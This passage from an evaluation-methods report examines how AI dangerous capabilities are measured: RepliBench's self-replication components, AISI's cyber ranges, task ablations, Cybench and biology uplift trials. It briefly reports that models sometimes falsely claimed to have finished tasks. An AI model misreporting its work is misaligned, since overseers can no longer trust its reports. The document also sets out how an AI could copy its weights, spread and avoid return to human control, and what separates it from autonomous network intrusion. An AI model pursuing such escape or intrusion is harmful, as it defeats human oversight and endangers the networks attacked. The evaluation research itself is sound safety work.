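This method depends on a history of attacks that experts can break down and estimate the costs of. Other dangers have little or no such history. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google notes that estimates of harm are highly uncertain because data are scarce. Its experts divide imagined scenarios into stages and, for each stage, compare the help they can get from a model with a short summary of what the internet already offers.

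Evaluators face the same problem with autonomous replication, in which an AI system creates copies of itself that spread across the internet. AISI's *RepliBench*, a 2025 benchmark, takes its components from a modified form of fault tree analysis, a technique engineers use to study accidents. They start with the outcome they fear, identify the conditions it would require, and then do the same for each condition. AISI continued until every branch ended in something it could test.

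AISI identified four main abilities a model would need: obtaining its own weights (the numbers that define a trained model), acquiring money or computing power, getting copies of itself running on new machines, and keeping them running while avoiding a return to human control. AISI divided these abilities into 20 families of tasks, with 65 individual tasks according to its text and 86 according to a diagram.

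A fault tree contains no cost estimates. It treats the components as necessary conditions, so AISI concludes that a model that can't do one of the tasks probably can't replicate on its own, at least by the route AISI considered. A model that can do all of them may still fail to replicate. Bottleneck assessments apply the same reasoning to a single ability and have the same weakness.

AISI tested seven models. The best scored over 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, but in only 9 when tested on the hardest variants. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) identifies that model as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The scoring was generous, because a model passed a task if any one of ten attempts succeeded. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on only 7% of them has a better than 50% chance of passing a task. A model could therefore do well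 in most families and still be far too unreliable to complete a long sequence of such tasks without retries.

The results were also uneven. Models were good at tasks with well-defined interfaces, such as navigating the websites of cloud computing providers. All of them failed the identity check representing those used by financial services, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running reliably. AISI concluded that a few key tasks were holding back autonomous replication. It expected models to improve at the identity check soon, because image generation had improved since the tests.

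Some failures did not reflect a lack of ability. Models sometimes reported that they had finished a task when they had done nothing, stopped early, or skipped a part that seemed ethically dubious.

Later models score much higher. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 task families, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models in the third quarter of 2025 were still better at acquiring money and computing power than at running copies on new machines and keeping access to them. The tasks are simplified versions of real ones, and AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean a model could replicate itself.

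RepliBench tests its components separately. Air and colleagues instead had agents attempt a whole sequence on deliberately vulnerable test machines, and the success rate rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The agents took over machines instead of renting them, and the Claude models copied the weights of an openly available model instead of their own. They therefore faced neither the identity check nor the protection of a company's weights, both of which AISI had counted among the main obstacles. Whether a component on AISI's list is necessary thus depends on how the agent obtains machines and whose weights it copies.

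*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reports related tests at Anthropic. Models with up to 30 billion parameters, small by current standards, could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed a simplified version of the whole chain. Anthropic had removed some of the security steps (Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns*, 2026), so this result does not show that the stronger models could complete those steps.

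## Where AI agents stop in simulated network attacks

Testing components separately, as AISI did in RepliBench, doesn't show whether an agent can use the result of one step in the next. A cyber range also tests this, and scoring each step shows how far a failed attempt got. In 2026 AISI published results for three ranges called The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy.

### What averages and completions hide

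In AISI's first study, no agent completed more than 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network. The network has about 20 machines in four subnetworks, and AISI now estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack, up from an earlier estimate of 14. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes its simulated networks, or ranges, as sequential chains that start after the attacker has gained access to the network. AISI counts the steps each agent completes and marks nine larger milestones. The last milestone is control of the whole network, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agents learn whether they have finished the whole task but get no signal about partial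 progress.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solutions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

Three of the ten attempts completed all 32 steps, so an average of 22 means the other seven completed about 18 on average, not far beyond Opus 4.6. The overall average therefore doesn't show where attempts tended to stop, and most of the new model's lead came from the few that got past whatever stopped the rest. Models with the same average can also differ in how many attempts they complete. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at around 22 steps too, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber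 evaluation* reports only 2 completions in 10 attempts.

Counting completions hides partial progress, because an attempt that ends at step 31 counts the same as one that ends at step 1. Before April, every model scored zero on that measure, although Opus 4.6 was getting halfway through the chain.

To find the weakest step, an evaluator would want to know how many attempts stopped at each step. AISI's charts instead plot the average number of steps completed against tokens used, and shade the area between the best and worst attempts. For some older models, the average covers 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens but only 5 beyond that, so a bend in the curve at that point may come from the smaller sample.

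### Why late steps leave little evidence

Only attempts that get past the early steps of a sequential range give evidence about the late ones. Suppose six of ten attempts stop at step 12, one stops at step 30 and three finish. The success rate is 4 in 10 at step 12 and 3 in 4 at step 30, but the second rate is based on only four attempts, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%.

The attempts that reach late steps may also be unusual. An attempt that reaches step 30 may have found useful information early by chance, which would make the late steps look easier than they would be for a typical attempt. It may also have used most of its tokens by then, which would make those steps look harder. If a model never gets past step 12, the record contains no evidence of its ability at step 30. Evaluators can measure that ability only by giving the model the results of the earlier steps,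 which is a form of task ablation.

Even a clear stopping point may have more than one explanation. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that it can't tell from the record whether the model lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or the ability to keep planning and working over a long task.

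On 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels, but on the range it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. If its individual skills match those of Opus 4.6, it probably falls short on the range because it is worse at sustaining a long attack. But step 12 may need a skill that the 70 tasks don't cover, and AISI has so few ranges that it treats the range comparison as the weaker evidence.

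### The specialist step was not the obstacle

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the attack has only seven steps. The attacker has to get through ordinary office IT systems as well as the industrial ones. One might well have expected the industrial part to be the bottleneck, since fewer people know how such systems work.

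In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the IT sections of Cooling Tower and did not complete it. AISI pointed out that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. An evaluator who saw only the overall result could easily have concluded that the model lacked industrial knowledge, and a company might then have aimed its safeguards at questions about industrial equipment.

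The April result doesn't show that the industrial steps were easy, either. It gave almost no information about them, because late steps usually go unobserved. Evidence about them came in May, when AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved later in its development) completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. It therefore managed the industrial steps in at least those three. AISI didn't say where the other seven attempts stopped, and some may have stopped at the industrial steps.

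Cooling Tower also shows that the number of steps in a range is a poor guide to its difficulty. The same checkpoint completed this seven-step range half as often as the 32-step one.

### How quickly the stopping points moved

| AISI's report, 2026 | Range | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
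| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The rise from 3 to 6 completions on The Last Ones is weak evidence by itself, because two models with the same underlying success rate would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. The change on Cooling Tower is more informative, because even one completion shows that the obstacle in the IT sections no longer always stops the model. That change took about a month and, as AISI observed, did not require the release of a new model.

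A company that cleared a model in April because the model could not get through the IT sections would have had to repeat the assessment in May. The April conclusion would have been out of date, even though the model the company was developing still had the same name.

Attackers who depend on open-weight models face the old obstacles for somewhat longer. In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, also found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did significantly worse on The Last Ones than the latest frontier models. The bottleneck in a given threat model therefore depends on which AI model the attacker can obtain.

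### The effect of the token budget

Where an attempt stops also depends on its token budget. AISI found that no model could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator with a limit of 10 million would have recorded no completions, and each attempt would have ended at whatever step the agent had reached when its tokens ran out. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, so it tends to make the late steps look like the obstacle.

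The slope of the curve helps separate agents that are stuck from agents that have run out of tokens. According to The Decoder, GPT-4o's curve flattens early, which suggests that more tokens would have helped it little. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100-million-token limit, so some of its seven failures in April may have needed more tokens. The average can mislead here too, because it keeps rising as long as some attempts progress, even if others have been stuck for hours.

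McFadyen and colleagues warn that time limits, caps on the number of turns or poor handling of the agent's memory can also produce a flat curve, so a flat curve does not prove that a skill is missing. In their experiments, once the record of an attempt grew too long, a summary written by the model replaced the earlier parts. An agent could therefore fail at step 20 because its summary left out something it had discovered at step 8, and the record would show only the failure at step 20.

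They also found that newer models usually make better use of large token budgets, so a test with a small budget understates progress between generations. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security-testing company Irregular, likewise recommends large budgets for recent models. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that, on AISI's narrow hacking tasks, the length of task that models can complete rose about 60% faster when AISI measured it with 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million.

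Large token budgets cost little compared with expert labour. AISI calculated that an attempt using 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. A result at 100 million tokens is therefore more relevant than one at 10 million for nearly any attacker in a threat model. Results at the lower budget are still useful to evaluators, because an attacker can make more attempts for the same money with a model that needs fewer tokens.

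### Zero Energy

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower both contain weaknesses planted for the agent to find. With Zero Energy, AISI tested whether models could break into a network that its designers had tried to secure. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route to success. The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) writes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

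The agents' only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in a row make it unlikely that the model often fails at any one step. They don't establish perfect reliability, since a model that succeeds 80% of the time would succeed 12 times in a row about once in 15 tries.

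GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. A cap of 70 million tokens would have turned about half of its successes into failures. GPT-6 Astra's medians were 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

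AISI spent five months on the range, and the models solved it the first time AISI tested them. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer. A range can't show which component skill limits a model that solves it every time, so AISI would need a harder one to learn more about where GPT-6.2 Astra stops.

It is also difficult to say what stopped GPT-5.6 Sol, because Zero Energy has no planted route and therefore no fixed list of steps to show where an attempt failed. Zorz quotes AISI's observation that the successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. This suggests that the newer models had become better at open-ended research, an ability that applies across the phases of an attack. But those models differ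 from GPT-5.6 Sol in many other ways, and AISI did not test whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have succeeded if it had gained only that ability.

Tests of individual skills do not settle the matter either. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on short challenges, each concerned with a single skill:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
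| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Few people would have predicted from these scores that one model would solve Zero Energy every time and the other never. But small differences grow over a long chain, and a score near 100% on Irregular's short challenges is weak evidence of performance on harder tasks. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes another possibility, which is that models that do well on individual tasks often fail when they have to put them in sequence or recover from their own errors.

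Evasion was by far the lowest of GPT-6 Astra's three scores and had hardly changed since GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still solved the range. Evasion may therefore have been its weakest skill without being the one that limited it. Whether evasion is the limiting skill could depend on how closely anyone is watching the network.

### Obstacles that the ranges leave out

AISI acknowledged in April that The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders and that agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy added automated protection on individual machines, but it had no security team and no human or AI response to an intrusion. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations of hacking ability should include environments with active defenders.

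Defenders would add a step to the attack and also limit retries. If people are watching the network, a clumsy attempt may lead them to remove the attacker and close the security gap. A step that an agent passes on its eighth try could then become the bottleneck, even though the agent's skill at it hasn't changed.

The ranges also leave out most of what an attacker does before getting in. In the survey, Google's security specialists estimated that reconnaissance and weaponization together take more than half of an attack's resources, and much of that work comes before the point where The Last Ones begins. The steps that take a human attacker the most resources may therefore fall largely outside the range, and an agent that completes it has not necessarily shown that it can do them.

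Anyone using a public version of the models would also face the developer's safeguards. AISI tested the OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards in place. Disabling the safeguards was the right choice for measuring ability. But for a misuser without access to an unprotected version, getting past them is another component of the chain, and the 12 successes provide no evidence about it.

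Zorz lists other ways in which Zero Energy was easier or simpler than many real networks. One of Windows' security features was off because it worked poorly in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, had no real users and did not rely on cloud services, as most organisations now do. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on other targets and found that it could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. However, AISI says that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could each have improved the results.

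AISI also misconfigured the range, giving the models access to internal parts of the network that they should have been able to reach only after breaking into other machines. The successes are therefore weak evidence that the models could have got through the outer defences. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed, presumably with the same flaw present, so the mistake did not make the range easy. It did in effect remove one component from the chain, and nobody can say how much difference that made without attempts on a corrected network to compare.

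## Supplying or removing one component: task ablations

In a task ablation, evaluators run the whole task, then supply, simplify or remove one component, run the task again and compare the results. AISI did something similar by accident when it set up Zero Energy incorrectly and gave the models part of the attack.

If an agent stops at step 12 of 32, a record of its steps doesn't show whether it could have completed the later ones. An ablation can provide some evidence. If evaluators give the agent a correct result for step 12 and it then finishes the task, step 12 was the only step stopping it. If it stops again at step 13, a model that improved only at step 12 would still fail.

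### What each direction shows

When an agent fails a task, evaluators supply a component to see how much its absence limited the result. When an agent succeeds, they remove one to see how much the success depended on it. Neither result directly identifies the limiting step.

In the cake example, 30 cakes in 100 arrive whole and on the day. Packing is the limiting step because the sender can improve it more than delivery. But an ablation that supplied a perfect version of each in turn would identify delivery as the limiting step, because flawless delivery would raise the number to 60 and flawless packing only to 50. Supplying a perfect component measures the largest possible gain, which may be much larger than the feasible one. Removing a component can also mislead. Without baking, there would be no cake to post and nothing would arrive, yet baking never goes wrong and improving it would not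 help.

Testing components one at a time can also misjudge their joint effect, because help with one step adds more once another obstacle is gone. Suppose a task has two steps, and an agent succeeds at each 30% of the time without help and always with help. Unaided, it completes the task 9% of the time. Help with either step raises that to 30%, a gain of 21 percentage points, and help with both raises it to 100%, a gain of 91 points. An evaluator who starts with both kinds of help sees a loss of 70 points from removing either one, but a loss of only 91 points from removing both. If success rates multiply, adding up the results of single tests therefore underestimates the joint effect of supplying components and overestimates the joint effect of removing them.

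### Prepared milestones and expert help

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this approach to estimate success rates that were too low to observe. They divided a task into ordered milestones and started the agent at each one from a prepared state, with the earlier milestones already completed. They then combined the milestone success rates into an estimate for the whole task.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) re-examined one of the results. On a task with four milestones, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten runs at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues put the chance of completing the whole task in one attempt at less than 1 in 2,700. By the same kind of calculation, 40 failed attempts at the whole task would support an upper limit of only about 1 in 12. The much lower limit comes from assuming that the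 agent must pass all four milestones and that their success rates multiply.

The limit also applies to a single attempt, whereas an agent outside the test could make many. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many tries at individual milestones the agent could make before they could no longer be 97.5% confident, based on the record, that its risk of completing the task was 1% or less. The answer is 185 tries if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. The same 40 failures can therefore be reassuring if a failed attempt erases the agent's progress, but nearly worthless as evidence if it doesn't. Both figures assume that an agent does no better from the states it reaches by itself than from the prepared ones.

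They also cite a test by Højmark and colleagues (2024), who found that milestone estimates can understate end-to-end success. The test used ten harmless tasks, such as debugging a program, which GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 completed often enough for the researchers to measure the true success rate. That rate fell inside the 97.5% interval for nine of the ten tasks when the researchers counted only runs that passed every milestone in the prescribed order, but it fell outside for seven when they counted every run that ended with the right answer. On one task, the milestone estimate was 39%, but the agent reached the right answer 79% of the time. Agents can skip milestones, take them in another order or find a route that nobody planned. For an evaluator who wants to rule out a danger, an estimate that is too low is worse than one that is too high, because the evaluator needs an upper limit.

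The prepared state also affects the estimate. On the hardest of the ten tasks, the agent's true success rate was 1%. The milestone estimate was 0.1% when the second milestone started from the agent's own few, poor results for the first, and 4.3% when it started from a human-written solution. An evaluator who supplies unusually good work for one step may make the next step easier than it would ever be in practice.

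If an agent made no progress even from a prepared state, Phuong and colleagues had it propose several next actions at each point, and an expert chose the first that seemed likely to make progress. The further down the list this action was, the more help the researchers counted, measured in bits of information. They then converted the total into an estimated success rate. But this method counts one bit, which halves the estimate, even when the expert accepts the agent's first suggestion, so the estimate partly depends on how long the task is. On a trivial task that the agent completed 96% of the time, the estimate was 0.4%, which is what eight accepted first suggestions would give.

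Højmark and colleagues proposed having the expert measure the share of suggestions that would make progress. The share was 98% for the trivial task, but 24% for another task that the agent completed 58% of the time.

### Guiding questions in Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) divides each of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from professional competitions into subtasks. Each subtask is a question whose answer a program can check, and the answer to the last is always the flag. An agent attempts the challenge either without guidance or by answering the questions in order. The questions supply some of the planning by directing the agent's attention, but the agent still has to find the answers.

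| Model | Flags found without guidance (of 40) | Flags found with guidance (of 40) | Subtasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 6 | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 7 | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 5 | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 4 | 4 | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 6 | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 3 | 2 | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 2 | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 3 | 8.2% |

With guidance, four models solved more challenges, one solved the same number and three solved fewer. Those three drops may be chance, because each was a single challenge and each model had only one attempt per challenge. When Zhang and colleagues gave two of the models three attempts and tried four versions of the agent software, guidance raised the best score in six of the eight combinations of model and software and left it unchanged in the other two.

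The size of the effect depended on the software. With the standard version, guidance left Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best-of-three score unchanged at 17.5%. With a version that gave the model fuller control of the command line, guidance raised the score from 20% to 27.5%. An evaluator who used only the standard version could have concluded that planning did not limit this model. Failing to draw out what a model can do (poor elicitation) can therefore hide the effect of a component as well as lower the overall score.

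The two conditions also differed in how many actions agents could take. Unguided agents could take 15 in total, while guided agents could take five for each subtask, or 25 on a challenge with five subtasks. Some of the guided agents' gain may come from the extra actions.

The subtask scores are a poor guide to what was stopping the models. OpenAI o1-preview answered more of the questions than any other model, but found no more flags with guidance than without it. Zhang and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-4o got an intermediate question wrong and still found the flag. No model solved the hardest challenge, which took the fastest human team almost 25 hours, even when the guidance pointed to the right technique, so not knowing which technique to use was at most one of the obstacles.

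### Hints and solver code in OpenAI's cyber ranges

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) compares three levels of help. OpenAI built two cyber ranges, one modelled on the network of a small online retailer and a simpler one with two machines. At the first level, the model received the goal and the means of logging in. At the second, it also received a rough plan. At the third, it received part of the code needed for a solution. OpenAI ran 30 trials at each level on the retailer's network and 16 on the simpler one.

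No model solved either range unaided or with hints, but o3 and o4-mini solved both with fairly high accuracy when given the code. Scoring differences can't explain this improvement, because the scoring was stricter with the code. OpenAI counted single attempts there, whereas a model at the other two levels needed only one success in 12. However, zero successes in 30 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%, so "unable" is slightly too strong.

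Unaided models did not get far through the milestones on the retailer's network. With hints, o3 and o4-mini got much further but stopped where they had to make the web server run their commands. With the code, they got past that step. The models seem to have had trouble first with working out what to do and then, once OpenAI supplied that, with carrying out a particular step. The unaided runs alone would have shown only the first problem.

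The hints identified the relevant parts of the network and the rough order in which to approach them. They therefore replaced both exploration and planning, so the results can't show which of the two the models lacked. The code probably conveyed much of the plan too. OpenAI did not test the models with help on the difficult step alone, which would have shown whether they could reach that step by themselves.

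Help is also useful only if the model can use it. Older models struggled on the retailer's network even when given the code, which they did not always read properly. OpenAI attributes the newer models' success partly to better use of tools and closer attention to instructions. When a model fails despite help, then, the evaluators may have supplied the wrong component, or the model may have been unable to use the right one.

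On the simpler range, o4-mini reached every recorded milestone unaided and failed only at the final step. The ablation result is consistent with this record, since hints did not lead to success but code did. OpenAI cautions that it left out some necessary milestones because they were hard to detect automatically.

### How much of a problem a model needs solved

Arithmetic makes the logic easier to check because every intermediate result is right or wrong. In *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026), a large "teacher" model broke word problems into steps and solved each step. It then wrote versions of each problem with one step already solved, with two, and so on up to all but the last. The *minimum scaffolding level* is the smallest number of solved steps at which the tested model answers correctly.

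In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. Suppose a model miscalculates her daily earnings. The evaluators first tell it that she uses seven eggs, and it still fails. They then add that nine are left to sell, and it correctly answers $18. An and colleagues conclude that the model can do the multiplication alone, but not the subtraction and multiplication together.

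The example also shows that a hint can help with more than one step. Anyone who knows that nine eggs are left no longer needs to know that she used seven, so the second hint replaces both earlier steps. In any chain of calculations, supplying a later result makes the earlier ones unnecessary. An and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes it harder to attribute a failure to a single skill.

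The researchers checked whether the rewording alone was helping. For three models, they took the versions that had turned a wrong answer into a right one and replaced the numerical intermediate results they had supplied with blank placeholders. The models then solved only 8% to 14% of these problems, for which a list of steps or a new wording was enough. Most of the gain therefore came from the intermediate results.

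The experiments covered six small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and three sets of problems. Qwen2.5-3B and Granite-3.3-8B had nearly the same overall score on calculations with dates and times (31.8% and 32.5%) but different weaknesses. On 65 scheduling problems that required the same mix of skills, Qwen2.5-3B could not solve 23% even when given every step but the last, compared with 8% for Granite-3.3-8B.

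Models often failed in context at skills that looked fairly strong in isolation. Arithmetic on durations was one of their better skills when tested alone, with 42% to 71% of answers correct, but it was among the most common obstacles in longer problems. On problems that required finding overlapping free time and then counting possible meeting slots, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 22% of the time with support for the first skill and 44% with support for both. An and colleagues see this as evidence that models have trouble coordinating skills.

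That may be so, but five steps at 71% each would all succeed only 18% of the time even if the model had no difficulty combining them. Supporting two skills also reveals more of the answer than supporting one. A comparison with the product of the separate rates, as Peng and colleagues recommend, would test coordination better.

The bottlenecks found also depend on how the teacher divides the problem. When An and colleagues repeated the analysis of dates and times with a different teacher, on average 3.7 of each model's five most common bottlenecks stayed the same.

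### Removing parts of a working agent

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Trace-to-Architecture*, had one AI agent improve another's harness, the software that feeds a model information and carries out its actions. They then removed parts of the finished harness. One test used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in ScienceWorld, a simulation in which an agent performs science experiments. They could switch off three parts of the harness separately: stored cards of advice, checks that block mistaken actions, and a memory of what the agent has already observed.

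The full system scored 85.2 on average over 241 tasks. Removing one part lowered the score by 14.3 to 20.2 points, and removing more than one lowered it by 27.8 to 47.5. The three single losses add up to 49.3 points, slightly more than the largest joint loss, so the parts' contributions overlapped a little. But two of the joint removals lowered the score by more than 35 points, the sum of the two largest single losses, and only one of them can have removed all three parts. Removing at least one pair therefore lowered the score by more than its two single losses combined. These comparisons are rough because each reduced version ran only once, and because a fatal mistake counts as −100, so the score is not a success rate.

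Wang and colleagues also counted the specific error that each part was meant to prevent:

| Part removed | Error it was meant to prevent | Tasks with the error, full system | Tasks with the error, part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice cards | Wrong facts or answers | 4 | 28 |
| Action checks | Committing to the wrong object | 0 | 30 |
| Memory | Repeating known observations | 14 | 48 |

This is better evidence than the scores alone that each part did its intended job, though the match was not complete. After the researchers removed the memory, some tasks newly ended in a fatal mistake even though the agent had not repeated itself in the way the researchers were counting. In those tasks, removing the memory lowered the score in some other way, which is visible only in the step-by-step record.

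Some components can't be tested by removing them. Wang and colleagues left the agent's operating rules in place because the agent could not run normally without them. If removing such a component caused a large drop in performance, that would show only that the system had broken down.

In another of their results, problems with producing or running code initially blocked a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 384 tasks that involved writing code to operate simulated apps. With the improved harness, it completed 216 of them, failed at a later stage on 150, and remained blocked on 18. The new harness differed in many ways, so this was not an ablation of one component, but it suggests that removing the first obstacle was enough on a little over half of these tasks.

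### When the score can't register the difference

Help has no measurable effect on a task the agent already completes. Wang and colleagues tried two changes to the harness, separately and together, on 32 simulated household tasks. Action checks raised the number completed from 21 to 31. With new advice cards added to the checks, the agent completed 31 in one evaluation and 30 in another, and the developing agent dropped the cards. The checks alone left only one task unsolved, so the evaluations could hardly have detected a benefit from the cards, even if the cards would have helped on harder tasks.

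An overall score can also fall when a component improves. In one ScienceWorld task, an earlier version of the agent failed to find its materials and scored 0. A revised version found them and completed part of the experiment, but then made a choice that failed the task and scored −100. Evaluators who looked only at the total scores would have concluded that the revision made the agent worse.

For dangerous capabilities, the main difficulty is now that models no longer need the help. In August 2025, GPT-5 could not solve any of OpenAI's cyber ranges unaided, according to a passage from its system card quoted by XBOW (2025), a security company. Ranges were still part of OpenAI's testing in March 2026, when the system card *GPT-5.4 Thinking* had a section on them. By September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described GPT-6 Astra as able, with the right tools and access, to find and exploit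 unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". A rough plan for a small retailer's network would probably add little to what such a model could work out itself.

RAND ran into the same problem with challenges from an earlier study, in which people had struggled even with AI assistance. Agents based on Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 solved each challenge in under an hour with little guidance. Evaluators can still remove a component from such a task, for example by withholding a tool, to learn what the agent depends on, but this doesn't show what limits it.

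## Trials that measure how much AI helps people

A task ablation shows what an AI agent can do when evaluators help it. In many threat models, though, a person does the work and AI only helps, so evaluators also need uplift trials, which measure how much better people do with a model than without one. Researchers give some participants access to AI and leave a control group with what they would have had anyway, usually the internet. Both groups then attempt the same task.

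In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets access to the AI. If participants could choose, the keenest might pick AI and do better whether or not it helped them. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, even in ways that nobody measures. If their results then differ by too much to be a fluke, researchers can attribute the difference to the AI.

The comparison estimates the average effect of access to AI on that task, in the time allowed, for people like the participants. Someone who gets access but barely uses it still counts in the AI group. Leaving such people out would make the comparison unreliable, because people who give up on a model may differ in other ways from those who keep using it.

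The findings therefore depend on whom researchers recruit and on the endpoint, the result they use to compare the groups. A trial with undergraduates reveals little about trained virologists, who have less to learn from a model but can judge its answers better. The endpoint could be a written plan, a single laboratory result or the completion of a whole sequence. Early studies mostly used written plans. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), cites an OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a slight and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet, and a RAND exercise that found no significant difference in the viability of plans. A written plan tests only one component skill, and someone who writes a good plan may still fail to carry it out.

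The difficulty of the task matters too. If nearly everyone in the control group succeeds, AI can't raise the success rate much. If nearly everyone in both groups fails, there are too few successes to compare.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial so far had the second problem. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran it from June to August 2025, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (It is the trial with 153 participants that CSIS compared with a study of protocol writing.)

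Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Half came from biological fields, so many knew some biology but were new to laboratory work. Over eight weeks, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and blocked email and messaging so that they couldn't ask other people for help.

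The trial randomly assigned 76 participants to a group with only the internet and 77 to a group that also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Before assignment, all participants received four hours of training in using AI models. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

There were five tasks, and participants could attempt each as often as they liked. Cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production formed the core sequence, which models the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence and uses a low-risk one. The researchers registered completion of all three as the main endpoint before the trial began. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the single tasks:

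| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
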